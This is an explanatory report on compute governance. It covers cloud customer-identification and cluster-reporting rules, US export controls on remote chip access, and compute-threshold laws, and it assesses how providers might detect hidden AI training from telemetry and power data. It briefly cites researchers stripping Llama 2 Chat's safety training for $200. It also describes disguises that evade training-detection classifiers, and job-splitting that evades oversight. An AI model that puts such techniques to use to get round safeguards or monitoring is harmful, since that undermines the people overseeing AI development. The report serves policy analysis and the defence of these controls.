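# The Compute-Visibility Assumption Behind Cloud Customer-Identification Rules and Cluster Reporting

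## Why governments look for AI training through chips and clusters

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, it runs on. Two of its instruments depend on someone being able to see where developers train large AI models. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet, to identify its customer and whoever owns or controls that customer. A cluster-reporting rule requires the owner of a very large AI computer to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. Both rules rely on the compute-visibility assumption, which is that frontier training needs a few large concentrations of chips that authorities can observe. Frontier training means training the most capable models of the day, at the largest compute budgets then in use.

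### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers (its parameters) used to turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs some text through the network, measures how wrong the prediction was, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly, then repeats the process with more text. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need about 1,200 years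 to do that at its full rated speed.

So developers divide the work. In data parallelism, the most common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. Each group processes its own share of the text and calculates its own adjustments to the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how the copies then synchronise. Without this step, they would become different models. A model of this size is also too large for one chip's memory, so engineers split each copy across several chips, which pass intermediate results to one another within every step.

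Chips training a model together must exchange a lot of data. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one set of adjustments stored as 16-bit numbers takes up about 810 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 18 hours to send it once, and a training run makes many thousands of these exchanges. Chips do no useful work while they wait for data. Erben and colleagues report that even in purpose-built machines, language-model training typically reaches only 20% to 60% of the speed listed on the chips' data sheets.

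This is why developers have put their chips close together and connected them with specialised high-speed networks. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1, and in July 2024 Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 at one site in Memphis. That many chips need a building with its own cooling and a very large electricity supply. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, the consumption of around 80,000 households.

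### Counting compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Analysts measure the total work that went into a model in FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 chip runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express computing power in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one training run.

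Four quantities give the compute of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Running 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would therefore take 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of cluster capacity, above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the example would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the US threshold in about 29. The US order also set a capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters, which is the peak output of 100,000 H100s.

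An authority that wants to find training runs has to use the formula in reverse, working from total FLOP to the size of the cluster it should look for. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s. But a FLOP threshold does not fix the size of the cluster, because the number of chips also depends on the other terms in the formula. A developer willing to train for a full year would need only about 8,000 chips, though Erben and colleagues think runs longer than a year unlikely.

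Compute is attractive as a yardstick mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check the estimate against the hardware or against the size of the model and its data, though the results of the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds specifically for picking out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

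### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to AI development, and ask which a government could control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. People have civil liberties, and their talent is hard to measure. Sastry and colleagues rate only compute "high" on all four of the properties they consider useful.

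- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The building can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a grid connection.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. While one user occupies it, nobody else can have the same computing power.
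- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth.
- **Supply-chain concentration.** A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

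A government would look at training, even though most of the harm would come from use, because training is the stage at which the developer has to gather a lot of hardware. A finished model is a file, so anyone who steals or downloads it can run it somewhere else, and running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

The visibility assumption depends most on detectability, and next on quantifiability, because an authority that has found a cluster must still work out whether it exceeds the threshold. Excludability matters mainly for rules that deny access to chips, such as export controls, but it also helps KYC because a provider that can refuse service can demand a customer's identity. A concentrated supply chain is not strictly necessary, since a government could detect large clusters even if there were fifty chipmakers. But if clusters become hard to detect, concentration makes it easier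 to track chips as they leave the factory instead. Each of the four properties can therefore fail separately, and losing detectability would not by itself make chips uncountable or export controls pointless.

### The assumption in five claims

"Frontier training is visible" is too loose to test. It breaks down into five narrower claims:

1. Frontier training needs a very large amount of compute.
2. That compute sits in a few places and belongs to a few owners.
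3. Authorities can find the sites.
4. The owner or the cloud provider can identify who is using the chips.
5. Dangerous capabilities appear only in models trained at that scale.

The assumption that advanced AI needs large amounts of compute has the best support. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350 million times over in 13 years, while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters, which they probably would not have done without a return. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, finds that frontier training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year. But the compute needed to match any particular older model falls every year as algorithms improve,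 so a rule based on compute can keep covering the leading models but will increasingly miss models at a fixed level of ability. Erben and colleagues add that developers now get some of their gains by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, or by training it on text that other models produced. A count of the operations in one training run captures those gains poorly.

There is strong evidence that ownership of AI computing power is concentrated, but training has begun to spread across several sites. Companies held more than 80% of the computing performance in the 2025 survey, up from 40% in 2019, and the United States hosted about three quarters of the total. According to Sastry and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. If the survey's trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, which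 a company would struggle to obtain at one site. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Methods that let distant groups of chips exchange data less often make this easier. The growth that made training easy to notice thus gives the biggest firms a reason to divide it. Several gigawatt-sized sites are still very hard to miss, but a rule that defines a cluster as chips in a single data centre, as the American order did, would count each one separately.

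The claim that authorities can find data centres is much safer than the claim that they can detect training runs. Sastry and colleagues think most data centres are easy to identify from satellite images. An owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, at a cost, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. It is harder to tell what a building is for, because most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that electricity data alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

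Even a correctly identified AI data centre may have many users. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, so the data centre's owner is often not the developer. Cloud providers know how much computing each customer buys from them, because they bill by the chip-hour. But a customer who splits one job among several providers shows each of them only a part, a practice that Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Erben and colleagues warn that when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, or close partners, the provider's records are less useful as an independent check. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no technical means of verifying them.

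As a general statement, the link between danger and scale is the weakest of the five claims. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The drafters of the American order evidently saw the problem, since they set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Cheap changes after training can also make a model more dangerous. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip. They conclude that compute governance suits risks from a small number of enormous general-purpose models, and that other dangers need other policies. That seems right. An authority would miss training runs it wanted to see if any of the other four claims failed, but it could watch every large cluster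 in the world and still miss the dangerous model if this one did.

The two kinds of rule depend on the claims to different degrees. A KYC rule can work even if officials cannot find the building, because the provider knows where its own chips are, but it fails if the customer can hide its identity or split the job. Cluster reporting covers the machine regardless of who uses it, but the government can catch an owner who fails to report only if it can find the machine independently.

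Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption load-bearing if its failure would defeat the plan. A signpost is an event or measured value that warns that such an assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. The number of chips in the calculation above, 32,000, can serve as a signpost because it falls whenever chips get faster, and the building that an authority has to notice shrinks with it.

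## What each rule requires regulators to be able to see

The United States proposed a customer-identification rule and a cluster-reporting rule in 2024, but neither took effect. The binding US rule on rented computing power dates from November 2026 and is an export control, so it applies only to data centres abroad. The EU, California and New York leave developers to count their own training compute. The rules require different parties to see different things, and the amounts of hardware that trigger them vary more than a hundredfold.

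### The American proposals of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The duty would have applied to any foreign customer who opened an account, no matter how little computing they bought. The provider would have had to collect and verify the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Foreign resellers of an American provider's service would have had the same duty.

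Most of this information would have stayed with the provider, which would have certified its checks to Commerce once a year. Commerce would have learned about a particular customer only if a foreign person used the service to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The provider would then have had 15 days to identify the customer and report what it knew about the training run, including an estimate of the number of operations. The proposal therefore assumes that a provider can identify whoever uses its chips. The training report also requires the provider to recognise what the customer is doing, which is harder.

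No final rule followed. When Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order in 2025, the training report lost its legal basis. The identification duty kept its basis because it stems from an order Trump signed in January 2021.

The cluster-reporting rule also came from Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A company developing a model using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its training, its security measures, who held the model's parameters and how the model did in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed to require these reports every quarter and have them cover plans for the next six months.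 BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

The order required a cluster's machines to be in a single data centre and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-site condition and raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second. Two buildings connected at that speed would then have counted as one cluster, which would have partly closed the gap for developers who split a training run between sites. Sites that trained together over slower links would still have counted separately.

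Neither text specified a number format. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second, so an owner could reach 10^20 operations per second with 100,000 chips if it counted 16-bit operations, or with 50,000 if it counted 8-bit operations.

On the 16-bit figure and at 40% utilisation, 25,000 chips, a quarter of the threshold cluster, would reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days instead of 29. That is still a practical length for a training run, and the owner would not have had to report the cluster. The duty on models would have applied to the run, but BIS would have relied on the developer to declare it. To check declarations of 90-day runs against the hardware, BIS would have needed a cluster threshold of about 32,000 H100s, a third of the one it proposed.

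Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalised its proposal. The cluster reporting duty had assumed that frontier training needs a very large amount of compute, that this compute is located in a few places, and that officials could find an owner who failed to report.

### Export rules before November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies in 18 allied countries could buy without a licence, and a single buyer elsewhere could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. TPP (total processing performance), the export-control measure of a chip's speed, is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP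 of 15,832, so the allowance came to about 1,700 H100s. Because the formula includes bit length, an H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16, which avoids the ambiguity in the cluster threshold.

Companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply for a standing authorisation. The broadest kind required its holder to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS could have run this system using paperwork from exporters and authorised companies, without locating any training runs. It needed to know where chips went, and it assumed that a country or buyer kept below its limit could not do frontier training. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

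That month it gave exporters guidance on the warning signs of diversion. It advised them to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, for instance by checking whether the site had enough power and cooling to run the chips ordered. By Sastry and colleagues' power figures, 10 megawatts can run at most about 8,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. The check was therefore suited to sites of roughly frontier scale. The guidance was not binding, and it relied on sellers to do the checking even though they had an interest in making the sale.

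In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth. This makes Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X eligible. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. BIS can verify the volume and the tests before a chip leaves the country, but the screening takes place in China, where American officials have little means of checking it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, so the policy may now matter less.

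### The remote-access rule of November 2026

From October 2023, BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips.

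The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. It took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips in a group. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or any of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is about 750 H100s. By the National Law Review's calculation, five racks of Nvidia's later GB200 system exceed it.

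The rule covers data centres anywhere except the United States, because a chip installed there has not left the country. It therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents American chips in Virginia. The rule proposed in January 2024, which has not been finalised, would have required the cloud provider to identify that customer.

BIS also extended the test beyond the direct tenant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary when an unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or just provides models to it. The one notable exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content. Anyone using that exception must tell BIS which restricted company it serves, how much TPP it provides and what checks it made.

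BIS counts access across linked data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A digital connection between them is enough. This test is broader than the 2024 cluster definition because it sets no minimum link speed. An operator also cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one pool of chips over several buildings.

It is less clear whose access an operator has to add together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single restricted company, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider the point unresolved. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from one data centre. If the operator has to add their access together, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and it needs a licence, but each firm counted separately is far below the limit.

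Export law already treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Under the new rule, a supplier also has to obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

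An operator that keeps no customer records should find it hard to buy chips, so BIS does not need to observe the workload or even know that the data centre exists. But this pressure works only on operators that still want American hardware, and only if the records are true, since a supplier would accept a complete and convincing set of false ownership papers.

A data centre that bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a restricted customer may also need a licence. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, even though the hardware has not moved. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this possible licence requirement and keep a record of the warning, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

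Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application alone is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although it appears to mean the 12 million TPP threshold.

Chips going to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also has a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities. BIS gets a running record of where chips go, through licence applications or monthly reports,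 before anyone starts a training run.

**Foundries and packaging.** A Chinese company could also design its own chip and pay a factory in another country to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced checks for foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs, and for the firms that package and test the chips. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled chip for data centres. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption and requires closer scrutiny of who designed the chip. According to Holland & Knight, designers with headquarters outside Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries cannot qualify as "authorised". This immediately affects firms in Israel that BIS has not separately approved. These controls depend on there being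 few advanced chip factories, and they would work just as well if regulators could not see any clusters.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) all the powers the rule relies on. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have added the missing power, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement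 inside the government.

BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones and wrote the duty as a condition on hardware. Governments routinely attach end-use conditions to exports, so the case for calling it an extension is fairly strong when a supplier is about to ship chips. It is much weaker when the chips have been in the same rack for two years and only the customer using them has changed.

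The treatment of past deployments is also disputed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered chips for which a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing, and it urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the agency's assertions about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". A court could reject BIS's reading of the 2023 rule and still leave the new threshold in place for future shipments.

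Congress may settle part of this. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill in July 2026. The act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. In early December, Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the act in the final bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking individual chips. Both houses still had to pass the bill. A clause that plainly covered rented computing would answer much of the objection for the future, but it would not show that BIS was right about 2023.

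Malaysia may adopt something closer to cluster reporting, though so far it has only announced the intention. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government could then compare the two figures to spot a site that had imported far more chips than its electricity supply could run.

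### Laws that rely on the developer's own count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

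California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest by revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

These duties apply whether or not an official has found the developer's cluster, and whether the developer trained in one building or ten. The laws are based on the assumptions that frontier training needs a great deal of compute and that the dangerous models are those above the compute threshold. They work well for a company that sells its models openly, because regulators already know who it is and can demand documents. A developer that trains in secret and never releases the model breaks the same law, but regulators have no independent way to find out.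 Detecting clusters would help regulators check whether developers are reporting honestly, but none of these laws depends on it day to day.

### How far apart the thresholds are

The table below converts the hardware thresholds into H100s at 40% utilisation. The power figures cover only the chips and their servers, and use Sastry and colleagues' rate of about 1.25 kilowatts per H100.

| Amount of hardware | H100s | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
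|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access threshold, 12 million TPP | 750 | 0.9 MW | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance, 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 2.1 MW | 170 days | 4.7 years |
| Site check in the May 2025 guidance | 8,000 | 10 MW | 36 days | 1 year |
| A quarter of the 2024 cluster threshold | 25,000 | 31 MW | 12 days | 116 days |
| 2024 cluster threshold, 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 125 MW | 3 days | 29 days |

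The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 1.6 billion TPP, some 130 times the remote-access threshold. The government wanted cluster reporting to identify the few machines that could train a frontier model within weeks, so it could ignore everything smaller. The remote-access rule is meant to keep a rival's companies from getting much advanced computing at all.

A restricted company that stayed at the limit for 90 days could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 and far less than frontier training requires. But the Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to prevent access at a level useful for training or running advanced models, and running a model takes far fewer chips. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large run from small rentals. To rent 32,000 H100s in lots below the threshold, a company would need more than 40 suppliers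 whose data centres were not linked into a single pool.

Nobody can pick out 750 H100s from outside, because they draw only about a megawatt, so BIS has to depend on what providers and suppliers know about their customers. If frontier training moved out of giant clusters, the 2024 reporting rule would have missed it, but the remote-access rule could still work as long as customers could not disguise who they were.

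TPP also doesn't account for how long hardware is used. A company that rented just under 12 million TPP for about 13 months could cross the EU's 10^25 threshold without reaching BIS's.

### The instruments compared

The last column uses short names for the five claims: large compute, few places, findable sites, identifiable users, and danger only at scale.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who reports or checks, and what | Status in early December 2026 | Claims it rests on |
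|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud customer proposal, January 2024 | Any foreign account; separate report for large training runs | Cloud provider: identity of customer and owners, details of the run | Proposal; no final rule | Identifiable users; for the training report, also large compute and danger only at scale |
| Executive Order 14110 and September 2024 proposal | Model above 10^26 FLOP; cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s | Developer: training, security, test results. Cluster owner: existence, location, computing power | Order revoked January 2025; no final rule | Large compute, few places, findable sites, danger only at scale |
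| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip exports worldwide, with 26.9 million TPP a year exempt per buyer | Exporters and authorised companies: chips by destination | Rescinded November 2026 | Large compute |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Warning signs of diversion; sites above 10 MW | Exporter: checks the buyer and site | Non-binding | Findable sites, identifiable users |
| China licence policy, January 2026 | Chips below 21,000 TPP and a memory-bandwidth limit | Applicant: volumes, test results, buyer's customer checks | In force; Nvidia has stopped H200 sales | Identifiable users |
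| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | More than 12 million aggregate TPP for restricted companies | Supplier and data centre: customer checks, ownership, licence applications | In force since November 19; authority in dispute | Identifiable users |
| AI Overwatch Act, remote-access provisions | Chinese access through overseas data centres | Depends on the final text | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet law | Identifiable users |
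| Malaysian disclosure duty | Operating a data centre in Malaysia | Data centre: chip imports and power use | Announcement | Few places, findable sites |
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Developer: notice to the Commission, risk evaluations, incidents | In force | Large compute, danger only at scale |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Developer: safety incidents; the largest also publish a safety framework | In force | Large compute, danger only at scale |
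| New York RAISE Act | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Developer: safety framework and incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large compute, danger only at scale |

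## What a cloud provider can learn about its customers and their workloads

A customer-identification rule can only be as good as the provider's records. Cloud providers know exactly how much computing each customer buys, but they have weaker evidence of who the customer is and usually must infer what the customer is doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers to work out what providers record.

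### A customer check, step by step

Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 4,000 H100s for 60 days to train a language model. The provider first collects the company's legal name, identification documents, and bank and tax details, and it logs the internet addresses and devices from which users connect. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. Even genuine documents prove only that the company exists, so the provider still has to find out who controls it.

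To satisfy the November 2026 rule, the provider must next look for direct and indirect owners in restricted countries and establish where the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. The provider can usually find this information in a listed group's published accounts. For a private company whose ownership runs through several countries, it depends mostly on documents that the customer supplies.

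Banks have the same problem, and for higher-risk clients they carry out "enhanced due diligence", which can include paying for an intelligence report on the client's owners. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers do the same for customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model. There are few such customers, so the expense should be bearable.

The provider then asks what the chips are for. Katten advises data centres to obtain a written statement of use and to sign a contract that bans resale and restricted-country use and lets them audit the customer and cut off its access. The statement is only the customer's word, and the contract helps only once the provider has discovered that the statement was false. Training on a restricted company's behalf is especially hard to detect, because the machines would behave the same way whoever the model was for.

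The provider knows the number of chips and the length of the rental much more reliably, because it bills for both. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. At full rated speed, 4,000 H100s could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, so the provider can be sure that this rental alone did not produce a 10^26 FLOP model. But it cannot tell from the bill whether the customer did one large run or many small ones.

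After the rental begins, the provider has to watch for changes. It will know at once if the customer rents more chips, but it will learn of a change in the customer's ownership only if it repeats the ownership check or the customer tells it. A switch from running a model to training one may show in the hardware's behaviour.

### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

By design, providers generally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. But they already monitor power draw and traffic between machines to keep their clusters running, and some also log how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns among them and little traffic to the internet.

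Training also involves steps that inference (running a finished model) does not. After each prediction, the chips calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction itself. They then update the parameters, which briefly lowers their power draw. In a large synchronised run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them.

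Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They thought a 5% error rate might still be too high, since a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Researchers published four further tests in 2026:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into Nvidia chips, which they read once a second for power, temperature, memory use and similar measures.
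- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables, where the operator's software could not alter the reading.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but recorded the declared work beforehand and looked for departures from it.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

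| Test | Hardware | Main result | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to 8 chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | 3.06% of samples without training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule | Within the 3% of errors |
| Kimpson | One H200, one small model | All 188 hidden episodes of training detected | At least 99.9% of samples detected | One in 8.8 hours |
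| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected within five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected over a day | 1% per five minutes; 0.1% per run over a day |

These false-alarm rates would produce many false alarms under continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari's rate is for 30-second samples, so a chip that never did any training would set off about 88 false flags a day. In practice the errors would probably be concentrated in particular jobs, and a provider could wait for a signal to persist. Kimpson's monitor does wait, and it still raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the same rate across 10,000 chips would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a provider would have to judge the cluster as a whole.

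Heim and colleagues propose reducing the load by first picking out the few customers whose hardware could train a frontier model, so that the classifier would not have to examine the great majority. The provider would then verify who those few customers are, ask what they are running and use the classifier to check the answer. Staff would look into the doubtful cases.

Hiding training is possible but expensive. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which raises the bill for a customer who pays by the hour. In small-scale training, evading the simulated site meter took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Rahman and Tajdari got their lowest detection rates when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. They caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging for detecting large runs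 because those always use many chips.

However, none of the tests measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. In the site-meter simulation, one main job drew 90% of the AI workload's peak power, which is much more realistic for a data centre dedicated to a single developer than for one shared by many customers. Other loads with a regular cycle can also trigger the meter. Kimpson's method depends on a clean recording of the permitted work, and with one faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm.

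All four tests are meant to show whether a chip is training, but a compute threshold applies to the size of a single run. To estimate that size, a provider has to infer from the traffic between machines which ones are cooperating, then add up their chip-hours. Ansari warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as they converge.

The November rule avoids most of this difficulty because it counts the computing power a restricted company receives, whatever the company does with it. Only the exemption for recommender systems depends on the workload. These classifiers would not help much there because they were built to detect training in general, not to tell a shopping recommender from a chatbot.

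### Customers that no single provider can check

**Developers with their own clusters.** Meta, Google and xAI train models on their own machines, so no outside company checks their identity or meters their use. Heim and colleagues argue that a large owner should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. A law could impose the same duties on the owner, but the company would then be keeping records on itself. It could also forge the readings from its chip counters, because it controls the software. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring an owner would require tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

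An inspector with their own power probe or site meter would not have to trust the owner's software, but they would need legal authority to install the device and a way to prevent tampering. Until such devices are in place, governments have to rely on what these developers report about themselves.

**Customers of several providers.** Suppose a developer rents 32,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 30 days each. At 40% utilisation, the rentals add up to 10^26 FLOP, but each provider counts only a third of that. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer using 32,000 chips stands out even if it leaves after a month.

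If the developer uses all three providers at once, each sees only about 11,000 chips, and someone has to combine the records to find the total. Banks face a similar problem with structuring, where a customer splits one payment into several to stay below a reporting limit. Providers would need to report in a common format and identify owners well enough to recognise when two customers are subsidiaries of the same company. As Rahman and Tajdari point out, they would also need to classify their own workloads reliably, or the combined figures would include a lot of ordinary computing.

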